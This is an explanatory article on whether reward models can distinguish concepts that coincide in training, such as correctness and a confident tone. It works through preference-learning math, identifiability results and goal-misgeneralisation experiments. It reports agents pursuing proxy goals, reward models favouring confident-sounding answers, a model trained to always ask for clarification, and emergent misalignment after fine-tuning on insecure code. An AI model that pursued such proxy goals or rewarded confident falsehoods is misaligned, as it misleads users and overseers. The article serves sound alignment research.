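# Whether learned reward models can distinguish concepts that coincide in training

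## Reward models, coinciding concepts and distribution shift

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an output or a piece of behaviour. Developers train it on human or automated judgements about which outputs are better, then use its scores where asking a judge every time would be too slow or expensive. Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training language models that became prominent with ChatGPT.

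The judgements do not always determine which property the scores should track. Suppose that every preferred answer in the data was correct and sounded correct, while every rejected answer was wrong and sounded wrong. A model that scores correctness and a model that scores sounding correct would both fit these data perfectly. They would differ only on kinds of answers missing from the data, such as wrong answers that sound correct. The intended concept is the property that the designers want the model to track, and a rival concept is a different property that fits the judgements equally or nearly as well.

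### How developers train and use reward models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard way to train a reward model. Developers sample two completions to the same prompt from a language model, and an annotator picks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number. Training adjusts the model so that the chosen completion tends to get the higher number, and the training loss depends only on the difference between the two numbers. Some projects collect more comparisons per prompt. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, annotators ranked between four and nine completions, and every pair in a ranking served as a comparison.

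The preference data records which answer an annotator preferred, but not why. One annotator may choose an answer because it is accurate and another because it is well laid out, and both choices are recorded the same way.

Reward models also take other forms. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, covers scalar models of the kind just described, generative models (language models instructed to act as judges) and implicit models. An implicit reward model is a language model trained directly on comparisons, without a separate scorer. Its score for an answer comes from how much more probable that training has made the answer. Lambert adds outcome reward models, which learn from single solutions labelled "correct" or "incorrect" rather than from pairs. Generative judges partly avoid the problem of coinciding concepts because their instructions can name the intended concept, but how a judge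 applies a word such as "accurate" still depends on its earlier training.

A reward model has three main uses. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes completions, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the language model so that high-scoring completions become more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N completions and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also use the scores to grade existing outputs, for instance to filter a data set. The first two uses search for high scores, so they put more weight than grading does on any cases where the score is high for the wrong reason.

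Classifiers and policies face the same difficulty. A classifier assigns inputs to categories and learns from labels instead of comparisons. A policy chooses actions and learns from the rewards they bring; in RLHF, the policy is the language model being trained. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a policy on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the experimenters then put coins in random places, the agent generally ignored them and ran competently to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, since the agent earned points only for reaching the coin, but going right had earned the same points on every training level.

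A reward model's or a classifier's output shows its verdict on a single input, but a policy's goal has to be inferred from a stretch of behaviour. A policy may also fail because it has lost its skill rather than because it pursues a different goal, so Langosco and colleagues separate the two failures. When a policy learns from a reward model, training can go wrong at two stages. The reward model may track a concept that only coincided in training with the one its designers wanted, and the policy may then learn a goal that only coincided with what the reward model scores.

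### Extension, coextension and separating cases

A concept here is a way of sorting cases, such as being correct, sounding correct, or being longer than a page. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, gives the standard definition of a term's extension as the class of all things the term is true of. His example of two terms that may have the same extension but different meanings is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". Concepts with the same extension are coextensive. For reward models, a claim that two concepts are coextensive must specify the collection of cases it covers, because two concepts can be true of exactly the same cases in one collection and of different cases in a larger one.

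A separating case is an input on which the intended and the rival concept give different verdicts. With two yes-or-no properties there are four kinds of answer, and perfect coincidence in training leaves two of the four empty:

| | Sounds correct | Sounds wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Is correct** | in training, preferred | separating case |
| **Is wrong** | separating case | in training, rejected |

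*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the same distinction for policies, between "distinguishing" and "non-distinguishing" levels of a game. In one of its environments, the intended goal is for a mouse to find a piece of cheese, and the rival goal is to reach the corner of the maze. Every training method and every mix of training levels produced policies that did well on the non-distinguishing levels. Their performance differed only on the distinguishing levels, where policies that missed the cheese often still reached the corner. A high score on held-out data is therefore weak evidence about which concept a model has learned when those data come from the same source that made the concepts coincide.

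### Four grades of coincidence

The weakest kind of coincidence holds only in the sample. For example, the correct answer may be the longer one in all five hundred comparisons, even though the same annotators and language model would occasionally produce a comparison where the correct answer is shorter. More data of the same kind will eventually separate correctness from length.

A stronger coincidence holds across the whole training distribution, meaning everything that the source of the data could produce and how often it would produce it. In CoinRun with the coin fixed at the right, for example, a million more levels from the same generator would contain no separating case. Only a change to the source would supply one. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin on the test levels. A looser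 link between two properties can also persist as more data is added. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the core features of an answer, on which preference really depends, from spurious features that merely correlate with preference. In its analysis, a model relies on the spurious features because of the distribution itself, so further comparisons from the same distribution do not remove that reliance.

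Two concepts can also coincide in every situation that the world actually produces. Quine's hearts and kidneys are meant to be like this, although Quine says only "perhaps". No search through existing animals would find an animal with only one of the two organs, but nothing rules one out, and a surgeon or a genetic engineer might make one. For a reward model that scores text, somebody can often create a case that separates the concepts just by writing the missing answer. Strictly speaking, the world has then produced such a case, so the coincidence was only of the weaker kind. If two concepts agreed on everything ever submitted for scoring, including the output of a system that searches for high scores, the choice between them would never change the model's scores. But nobody can inspect everything that will be submitted in advance.

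The strongest grade is coincidence by necessity. A closed figure with straight sides has three angles exactly when it has three sides, so no possible figure can separate "triangular" from "trilateral". Philosophers disagree about whether these are two properties or one. According to the modal theory of properties, necessarily coextensive properties are identical. Marshall (2022), in *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory*, examines a well-known objection by Elliott Sober, who imagined a machine with two detectors in a row. The first lets a piece of wire through only if it forms a closed figure with straight sides, and the second only if it has three angles. Sober held that a wire comes out because it is triangular and not because it is trilateral, so the two properties must differ. Marshall replies that the second detector responds only to the wire's having three angles, which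 is less than being a triangle, and that nobody can justify both halves of Sober's claim about the machine as a whole.

The machine is a useful model of a scorer, whoever is right about properties. No single wire put in at the front will reveal whether the machine counts angles or sides. But when figures are put directly into the second detector, an open figure with four sides and three angles passes and a closed four-sided figure does not. This experiment shows that the second detector responds to angles, even though the machine as a whole treats triangles and trilaterals alike.

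Sensitivity to wording does not separate two necessarily coextensive concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives the example of a job applicant who hears of either a 40% chance of success or a 60% chance of failure. The two statements are necessarily equivalent, yet people who hear the first are more inclined to expect a good outcome. A reward model might likewise score the two sentences differently, but because they have the same content, the difference would only show that the model is sensitive to phrasing.

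### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a change, between training and use, in which inputs occur or in how their properties go together. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, measure these two changes separately. They assume that some features of an input determine its label and others do not. Let $z$ stand for the features that do not, $y$ for the label, $p$ for probabilities in training and $q$ for probabilities in use. Let $S$ be the set of values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two settings, and $T$ the set of values that occur in both but with a changed link to the label. Then

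$$D_{\mathrm{div}}=\tfrac12\int_{S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,\qquad D_{\mathrm{cor}}=\tfrac12\int_{T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

The first quantity, diversity shift, is large when the data encountered in use has features that the training data lacked, or lacks features that the training data had. The second, correlation shift, is large when features that appear in both are paired with different labels in use than in training. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1.

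Their example of correlation shift is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. Colour is strongly correlated with the label in training, and the correlation reverses in the test set. In an idealised version, with both colours equally common, colour would match the label in every training image and mismatch it in every test image. Diversity shift would then be 0, because both colours appear in training and test, and correlation shift would be 1, the maximum. A classifier that had learned to predict the label from colour would get every test image wrong.

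People can't always see correlation shift. Ye and colleagues found a fair amount of it between the photo collection ImageNet and its variant ImageNet-V2, which look almost the same, though neural networks perform differently on them. They also tested a range of training algorithms meant to cope with distribution shift. Most of these beat ordinary training on no more than one of the two kinds of shift, so success on one kind is little evidence of success on the other.

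A new input does not necessarily separate two concepts that coincided in training. A confident, correct answer in a language absent from the training data is new, but it is both correct and correct-sounding. A confident falsehood in plain English does separate these concepts, even though confidence and falsehood each appeared in training, because their combination is new. Two concepts that coincided perfectly in training can differ only on a combination of properties that training did not contain. Such a combination counts as a new input if the properties are considered together, or as a changed link between them if they are considered one at a time.

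Training a policy with a reward model also causes distribution shift, because the outputs that the reward model scores change as the policy learns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting loss of accuracy a reward-model generalisation gap, which is the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's outputs.

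### A causal picture of two properties

A causal graph shows why two properties are correlated, which the correlation alone does not. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Suppose knowledgeable writers tend to be both correct and confident, and annotators reward only correctness. The graph then has arrows from knowledge to correctness, from correctness to the annotators' verdict, and from knowledge to confident tone. Tone predicts the verdict very well, but no arrow runs from tone to the verdict because annotators do not reward tone.

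An intervention sets one variable directly and lets the others respond as they normally would. For example, an editor who makes a correct answer sound hesitant without changing its content intervenes on tone, which removes the arrow from knowledge to tone. In this graph, the annotator's verdict would stay the same. The reward model's score is another node, and it could depend on correctness, tone or both. If correctness and tone never vary separately in training, all three possibilities can fit the data.

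A counterfactual question is about a particular answer, such as what score it would have received if its tone had been hesitant and everything else behind it had stayed the same. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) build their method on such questions in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. In their causal graph, true quality depends on the question and on "causal attributes" of the answer, such as factuality and relevance, while length or formatting may only correlate with it. Because they consider an ideal counterfactual text unattainable, they have a language model write an approximation, with instructions to change one attribute and as little else as possible. They also assume that causal attributes would affect quality in the same way with other annotators or answer generators. This is plausible for factuality but less safe as a description of what annotators reward, since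 some of them may like a confident tone for its own sake. In that case, the graph should include an arrow from tone to the annotator's verdict.

### Three questions in one

The question of whether a reward model can distinguish coinciding concepts has three parts. One is whether its scores differ between cases where only one of the concepts applies. The two empty cells of the table above describe such cases, a correct answer that sounds wrong and a wrong answer that sounds correct. If the model scores these equally, it has conflated the two properties, and neither concept alone describes what it rewards.

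If the scores do differ, only a higher score for the correct answer matches the intended concept. A system can distinguish two concepts and still follow the wrong one, as the CoinRun agent did when it went to the end of the level instead of the coin on the test levels.

A training method may happen to favour the intended concept, so the model does the right thing even though its developers had no good reason to expect it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), drawing on earlier work, holds that limited preference data is not enough to distinguish the true reward function from incorrect alternatives. That claim is about the data alone. A developer who also has the trained model is in a much better position if they have thought of the rival concept and can write and reliably judge cases that separate it from the intended one.

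## What preference data can and cannot determine

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the scores of two answers into the probability that one beats the other. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), it assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

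$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2.2 gives about 0.9. Training searches for the reward function $r_\theta$ under which the recorded choices are most probable, which means minimising

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^w)-r_\theta(x,y^\ell)\big),$$

where $y^w$ is the answer that won a comparison and $y^\ell$ the answer that lost.

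Preference data cannot determine the absolute level of rewards. The predicted probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would leave them unchanged. This is harmless when the rewards are used to rank answers to the same prompt, but it can cause problems when a developer uses a single cut-off to filter answers to many different prompts.

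### Two properties that always coincide

The more serious gap appears when two properties always occur together. Let $a$ be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $b$ be 1 if it sounds confident and 0 if it sounds hesitant. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of the two:

$$r=w_a a+w_b b.$$

Every training pair sets a correct, confident answer, written $(1,1)$, against a wrong, hesitant one, $(0,0)$. The first has reward $w_a+w_b$ and the second has reward 0, so the sum of the weights is the only thing about them that affects the fit. If annotators prefer the first answer 90% of the time, the best fit has

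$$w_a+w_b=\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}\approx 2.20.$$

A million more comparisons of this kind would fix the sum to more decimal places without revealing anything about how it divides between the two properties. Three of the possible divisions are:

| Weights $(w_a,w_b)$ | Property rewarded | Probability that (1,1) beats (0,0) | Probability that (1,0) beats (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.2, 0) | correctness | 0.90 | 0.90 |
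| (0, 2.2) | confidence | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| (1.1, 1.1) | both equally | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The last column shows the predictions for a choice between a correct answer that sounds hesitant and a wrong answer that sounds confident. The three models fit the training data equally well, but they predict very different results. Other weights also fit, such as $(4.4,-2.2)$, which penalise confidence and predict that the correct answer wins with a probability above 0.99.

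The weighted sum is itself an assumption. A model that gives 2.2 points only to answers that are both correct and confident would fit the same data, and so would one that gives 2.2 points to any answer that is correct, confident, or both. A correct but hesitant answer would get 0 points from the first model and 2.2 from the second.

Held-out comparisons, which developers set aside before training to check the model, would also all compare $(1,1)$ with $(0,0)$. All the models above assign the same probability to every such pair, so they have the same test accuracy and test loss.

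### When a few pairs separate the properties

Perfect coincidence is an extreme case. Suppose instead that one pair in a thousand compares $(1,0)$ with $(0,1)$, and that annotators prefer the correct answer in 90% of these pairs as well. This adds a second equation, $w_a-w_b\approx2.20$, which together with the first gives $w_a\approx2.20$ and $w_b\approx0$. The weights are now identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind, together with the assumption of a weighted sum, would leave only one solution. Comparing $(1,1)$ with $(0,1)$ would also identify the weights, because those rewards differ by $w_a$ alone.

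A held-out test would still barely register the wrong solution. The correctness model agrees with the annotators on 90% of all pairs. The confidence model agrees with them on 90% of the ordinary pairs and 10% of the separating ones, so its accuracy is

$$0.999\times0.90+0.001\times0.10=0.8992.$$

It loses only 0.08 percentage points of accuracy. On a test set of 10,000 pairs, the standard error of the accuracy is about 0.3 points, nearly four times as large. The gap would reach two standard errors only with more than half a million test pairs. Even then, a developer would have to know that the best possible accuracy was 90% rather than 89.9%, and nobody knows that figure so precisely for human annotators.

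A test set of 10,000 pairs would contain about ten that separate confidence from correctness. The confidence model would agree with the annotators on roughly one of those ten and the correctness model on roughly nine, but this difference would barely show up in the average over the whole test set. To find the ten pairs, somebody has to suspect that the model rewards confidence and then label the answers for confidence.

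The training loss also barely distinguishes the two models, since the confidence model's average loss per pair is only about half a percent higher than the correctness model's. If the model had only two adjustable weights, this difference would be enough to tell the two concepts apart, because 100,000 training pairs would include about 100 that separate them, and those would determine $w_a-w_b$ to within about 0.3. A large neural network has many more ways to fit those 100 pairs, including treating them as exceptions.

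### Which ambiguities matter

Several reward functions may fit the same data without causing any trouble. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether the ambiguity matters. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce in unlimited quantity, and let $g(R)$ be whatever the developer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient if, for every two reward functions,

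$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

In the example with perfect coincidence, every pair of weights that adds up to 2.2 produces the same data. This ambiguity is harmless if the developer only wants to rank $(1,1)$ against $(0,0)$, because the condition holds, but the condition fails if the developer wants to choose between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. A better learning algorithm cannot fix this from the data alone, because the data are the same whichever pair of weights is correct.

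Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, makes a similar distinction. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls the harmless kind of ambiguity representational. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states lead to the same best behaviour in every environment, since they differ only in their zero point and unit. A constant reward is consistent with any behaviour, because all behaviour is then equally good, and the paper counts this ambiguity as representational too.

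Their other kind, experimental unidentifiability, arises when two reward functions explain the behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. They give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square $x$. Only $x$ may be rewarding, or another square, $y$, may carry a smaller reward, and the agent passes through it whenever doing so adds no steps. Both explanations fit the behaviour in the original maze, but moving the walls can show which is right. In one altered maze, the agent goes to $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, which shows that $y$ is rewarding and roughly how its reward compares with that of $x$.

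Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with complete freedom to design environments can remove all the experimental ambiguity. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, halving the list of candidates each time, until only the best and the worst state remain. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. By adjusting the odds, the experimenter can find the state's reward as precisely as they like. The number of experiments grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error. By contrast, in simulations on a 10-by-10 grid where the largest reward was 10, the best method using a single maze still had an error of more than 5.

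With preference data, annotators replace the agent, and new pairs of answers replace new mazes. An experimenter can write a correct but hesitant answer and a wrong but confident one, and ask annotators which they prefer. But the theorem assumes an agent that always acts optimally, and annotators make mistakes. Even perfect identification would recover the annotators' own reward, including any liking for confidence for its own sake.

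Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a harmless ambiguity can quickly become harmful. They consider agents that are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so, following either of two standard formulas. If the formula is right, the agent's behaviour determines how the true reward ranks every policy in the environment where the learning took place, so the remaining ambiguity has no practical effect there.

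The guarantee fails if the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 for the outcomes have the same average as rewards of 2 and 0, so behaviour in that environment cannot distinguish them. The behaviour determines only the average, much as the comparisons in the worked example determined only a sum. If the action later leads to the second outcome every time, it is worth 1 under the first pair of rewards and 0 under the second.

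Skalse and Abate use a scale from 0 to 1 to measure how badly one reward function can mislead somebody who cares about another. They prove that after any change in what actions lead to, however small, reward functions that fit the original behaviour can be 1 apart in the new environment. The same is true after any change in how steeply the agent discounts later rewards, provided that its actions affect what happens next. These are worst-case results about behaviour, not preference pairs, and they allow a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. Anybody with grounds to exclude some of those reward functions would face less ambiguity.

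### Overlap

The first version of the worked example fails a condition known in causal inference as overlap, or positivity, which requires every combination of the relevant properties to occur in the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply this condition to preference learning by treating a pair of answers as the treatment and the annotator's choice as the outcome. They ask when recorded choices can be used to infer what annotators would have chosen for a pair they never saw.

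Three assumptions are enough for preference data to determine how annotators would, on average, judge any pair of answers. First, the recorded choice must be the one the annotator makes when shown that pair. Second, nothing unrecorded may influence both which pairs an annotator sees and how that annotator judges them. This second assumption fails, for instance, if medical experts write the questions that elicit jargon and also like jargon more than other people do. Third, every possible prompt and pair of answers must have some chance of appearing.

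Taken literally, the third assumption is hopeless for text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with overlap between underlying features, such as correctness and length, and add the assumption that these features capture everything that affects the reward. If $Z^X$ stands for the features of the prompt, and $Z$ and $Z'$ for those of the two answers, the condition is

$$0<P(Z^X=z^X,\;Z=z,\;Z'=z')<1\quad\text{for all }z^X,z,z'.$$

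The prediction for an unseen pair is then the average choice among training pairs with the same features. In the worked example, two yes-or-no properties give four kinds of answer and therefore 16 ordered pairs. If the properties always coincide, at most two of these pairs appear in the data. The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. If the reward is a weighted sum, one kind of comparison that separates the two properties can replace many of the missing ones.

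Real data sets usually have only a little overlap, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much that matters. They used UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and answers scored from 0 to 5 on several qualities, and defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following. This reward determined which answer won each comparison, but the reward models were trained only on the texts and the winners. They built four training sets of 15,000 pairs, which differed in how strongly an advantage in truthfulness correlated with an advantage in instruction-following. They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation, and on pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

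| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The ordinary test barely detects the problem. As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, accuracy falls by 1.7 points on familiar pairs and by 6.7 on conflicting pairs. The correlation does not explain the whole gap between the two columns, since conflicting pairs were 4.8 points harder even without it. The two qualities favor different responses in such pairs, which tends to make the rewards closer. The models had not switched to judging by truthfulness alone. A model that did so would have got nearly all the conflicting pairs wrong, because instruction-following had three times the weight.

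Across UltraFeedback, the correlation between the two qualities is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would get without manipulation. Separating pairs were also fairly common. If score differences followed a normal distribution, about 14% of pairs would conflict even at a correlation of 0.9, compared with 0.1% in the worked example. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore call this a statistical problem, which enough data would in principle solve, rather than a failure of identifiability.

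Their second experiment includes a case with no overlap, meaning that the annotator's aim always matched the type of prompt in training. It used comparisons from HH-RLHF, a data set with one set of prompts about helpfulness and another about harmlessness, in a version that labels every pair for both aims. The reward models received the annotator's aim as an input and were tested on pairs where aim and prompt type did not match. When the two were unrelated in training, a plain model scored 60.0%, and a model with an added penalty, designed to stop its internal features from revealing the aim, scored 63.7%. When they always matched in training, the plain model scored 54.9% and the model with the penalty scored 53.5%. In this experiment, the penalty improved the score only when the training data included mismatched pairs.

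### A proof that training can select the wrong goal

These results concern what the data reveal. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn to what a training method may produce. They describe an agent as something that supplies a policy for every distribution of situations, and call it robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy is the best available on each. Their Lemma 1 has three premises:

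1. The training method may output any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions, as judged by the training goal $U$.
2. The training environment is ambiguous between $U$ and another goal $\tilde U$. On every training distribution, the two goals have exactly the same set of optimal policies.
3. The goals diverge substantially. On some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ does very badly by the standard of $U$.

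The conclusion is that the method may output an agent that does perfectly in training and pursues $\tilde U$ elsewhere.

Suppose an agent is optimal for $\tilde U$ on every distribution. By the second premise, its policies on the training distributions are also optimal for $U$, so it is robustly capable there. By the first premise, the training method may therefore output it. By the third premise, this agent does very badly by the standard of $U$ on some distribution.

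The worked example meets the second and third premises if the agent's task is to pick one of two answers. Picking the correct answer and picking the confident one are the same policy when the choice is always between $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, but when the choice is between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, an agent that picks the confident answer is always wrong. Friedl and colleagues give a more realistic case, in which an agent learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are right, predicting whether the code is correct and predicting what the engineer would say are both optimal in training. The two predictions differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The same paper uses the lemma to prove its theorems about honest answers.

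The second premise requires the two goals to agree exactly in training. If even 0.1% of the training choices are between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the goals have different optimal policies and the lemma does not apply. An agent that followed confidence would then be slightly worse than optimal in training. Training usually produces agents that are only close to optimal, which the lemma does not cover, and the calculation of test accuracy above shows how close to optimal an agent with the wrong goal can be.

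### How much behaviour can rule out

An observer who cannot identify an agent's reasons for acting may still rule out some of its future decisions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates when this is possible. It assumes that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. The observer knows those effects too, but not what the agent's model predicts for other environments.

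Their main example is an agent that chooses between two medical treatments, A and B. The agent will soon treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to a particular value. In training, 40% of patients already had that blood pressure. Treatment A worked for all of them (40% of all patients), and treatment B worked for half of them (20% of all patients).

The training data do not show how the other 60% would respond once the second drug had changed their blood pressure. In the worst case for A, all of them would recover with B and none with A. Treatment A would then succeed in 40% of patients and B in 80%, a difference of −0.4 for A. In the worst case for B, A would succeed in 100% of patients and B in 20%, a difference of −0.8 for B. An internal model matching either case would fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer cannot exclude either treatment.

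The observer could have ruled out B if over two thirds of the training patients had had the new blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, because A would then have come out ahead in every compatible model. Bellot and colleagues also prove that evidence from several environments narrows the range. But if the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, no behavioural data can rule out any decision.

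All of these bounds depend on knowing the agent's goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has adopted its own measure of the patient's health instead of the intended one. If the agent's measure is good in at least 90% of the training cases where the intended measure is good, the guaranteed bounds loosen from −0.4 to −0.64 and from −0.8 to −0.82. Without any assumption about how the two measures relate, the bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and behaviour provides no information about what the agent will do in the new environment.

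### Possible is not the same as likely

Lemma 1 shows that a method which is indifferent between solutions may go wrong, but not how likely that is. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either, so the lemma shows only that developers cannot rule out the wrong goal on these grounds. It would hold whether the method produced the wrong agent once in a billion runs or every time. Real training methods are not indifferent, since they favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

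Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call perfect correlation between two properties unrealistic in practice, and that seems right for properties such as length and tone. Their point is weaker when the two properties are what is true and what the evaluator believes. If the evaluator supplies the labels, a case where the evaluator is wrong cannot enter the data with the right label.

In the worked example, annotators' choices don't help determine whether they reward correctness or confidence when one answer has both qualities and the other has neither. Suppose the odds are initially even between correctness, with weights $(2.2,0)$, and confidence, with weights $(0,2.2)$. Any result of comparing $(1,1)$ with $(0,0)$ has the same probability under both hypotheses, so the odds are still even after a million comparisons. If an annotator then prefers a correct, hesitant answer to a wrong, confident one,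 the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of correctness. A second such choice makes them 81 to 1.

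## What decides which concept is learned when the data do not

When several reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, training still ends with one of them. Whatever makes a learning method prefer one such solution over the others is called its inductive bias. It comes from the optimiser, the network's design, the input encoding and the initial weights. The worked example with two weights is small enough to show several of these effects by hand.

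### Gradient descent on two tied weights

Gradient descent changes each weight in small steps, in proportion to how much that change reduces the loss. In the example, correctness ($a$) and confidence ($b$) always occur together, the reward is $w_a a+w_b b$, and annotators prefer $(1,1)$ to $(0,0)$ 90% of the time. Each step therefore changes both weights by the same amount,

$$\Delta w_a=\Delta w_b=\eta\,\big(0.9-\sigma(w_a+w_b)\big),$$

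where $\eta$ is the step size. If both weights start at zero, they rise together and stop at $(1.1,1.1)$, where their sum is 2.2. The resulting model is indifferent between a correct, hesitant answer and a wrong, confident one. The data did not ask for an even split, which came from the equal starting points and equal steps.

Now suppose that confidence enters the input at three times the scale, so that a confident answer has the value 3 where a correct one has the value 1. The same change in $w_b$ now moves the reward three times as far, so gradient descent takes steps three times as large in $w_b$. Throughout training $w_b=3w_a$, and the weights settle where

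$$w_a+3w_b=10\,w_a=2.2.$$

Correctness then contributes 0.22 points to the score and confidence contributes 1.98, or nine tenths of the total. The model fits the training data exactly as well as before, but it now prefers $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ with probability only $\sigma(0.22-1.98)\approx0.15$. In general, a property at $k$ times the scale of the other contributes $k^2/(1+k^2)$ of the score, which is 99% for $k=10$.

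The starting weights also matter. With equal scales and a start at $(1,0)$, both weights still take the same steps, so the difference between them stays at 1. Training ends at $(1.6,0.6)$, and the correct, hesitant answer wins with probability 0.73.

Inductive bias can still matter when the data distinguish the two concepts. If one pair in a thousand compares $(1,0)$ with $(0,1)$, the weights are identifiable. But if the two features have equal scales and both weights start at zero, the difference $w_a-w_b$ follows the same path as the sum 999 times more slowly. A developer who stops when the loss seems to have levelled off will get something close to an even split between the two weights.

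### Simplicity and availability

Among all the weights that fit the tied data, gradient descent from zero finds those with the smallest sum of squares. This is one precise sense in which training is biased toward simple solutions. Simplicity in this sense depends heavily on how the inputs are encoded. In the same example, tripling the scale of one input changed the simplest solution from an even split to one that relies mostly on confidence.

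In work on large networks, researchers often refer to a feature's availability, which is roughly how strongly it shows in the input and how easily the network can extract it. A confident tone shows in a few words, but checking a proof can take many steps. When confident tone and correctness coincide in the training data, a reward model would probably learn tone first.

The best-known early experiments on such shortcuts concerned image classifiers. A photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so a classifier could learn the label "cat" from either. To separate the two, researchers in the late 2010s made images that combined one animal's outline with another animal's skin. Standard convolutional networks mostly classified these images by the skin, whereas people mostly used the outline. The networks probably relied on skin because they apply the same small filters across the whole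 image, which suits detecting repeating patterns.

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) varied availability directly in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They trained image generators on shapes in two colours and two sizes, leaving out one of the four combinations. They controlled the strength of each property's signal by changing the contrast between red and blue and the difference between large and small. Generators learned a property sooner when its signal was stronger. When asked for the missing combination, a small blue circle, generators trained with a strong size signal at first drew circles of the right size in the wrong colour, and those trained with a strong colour signal did the reverse.

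With enough further training, the generators drew the missing combination correctly. They could do this because the three combinations in the data already showed colour and size varying separately. If two properties coincide perfectly, learning the first can remove the error needed to learn the second, as happens in the worked example once the score gap reaches 2.2.

Simplicity can also favour an unconditional rule over a conditional one. Researchers at Google DeepMind encountered this in 2026 when they tried to teach the language model Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. In their examples, the requests were unclear and the model asked, which fit both "ask when the request is unclear" and "always ask". The trained model asked for clarification even when the request was "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable by itself, and the problem was visible only across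 the whole data set.

### What pretraining changes

Most reward models begin as language models that have already learned to predict a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. In terms of the worked example, pretraining can change both the starting weights and the scale at which each property reaches the scoring layer. If a network has learned to track whether statements are true, $w_a$ can apply to that property, which is not possible in a network that registers only tone.

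Most experiments on this question train language models to generate text rather than score it. The influence on which concept is learned should carry over to reward models, which start from the same kind of network, but it may be stronger or weaker.

Small differences in pretraining can change how a model generalises after fine-tuning, the shorter training stage that adapts a pretrained model. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports that models whose pretraining differed only in the random seed generalised differently after the same fine-tuning. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compares models saved at different points of pretraining. In one test, the saved models were fine-tuned on code with security holes, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The same code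 made some of the saved models more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect switched repeatedly between the two as pretraining progressed.

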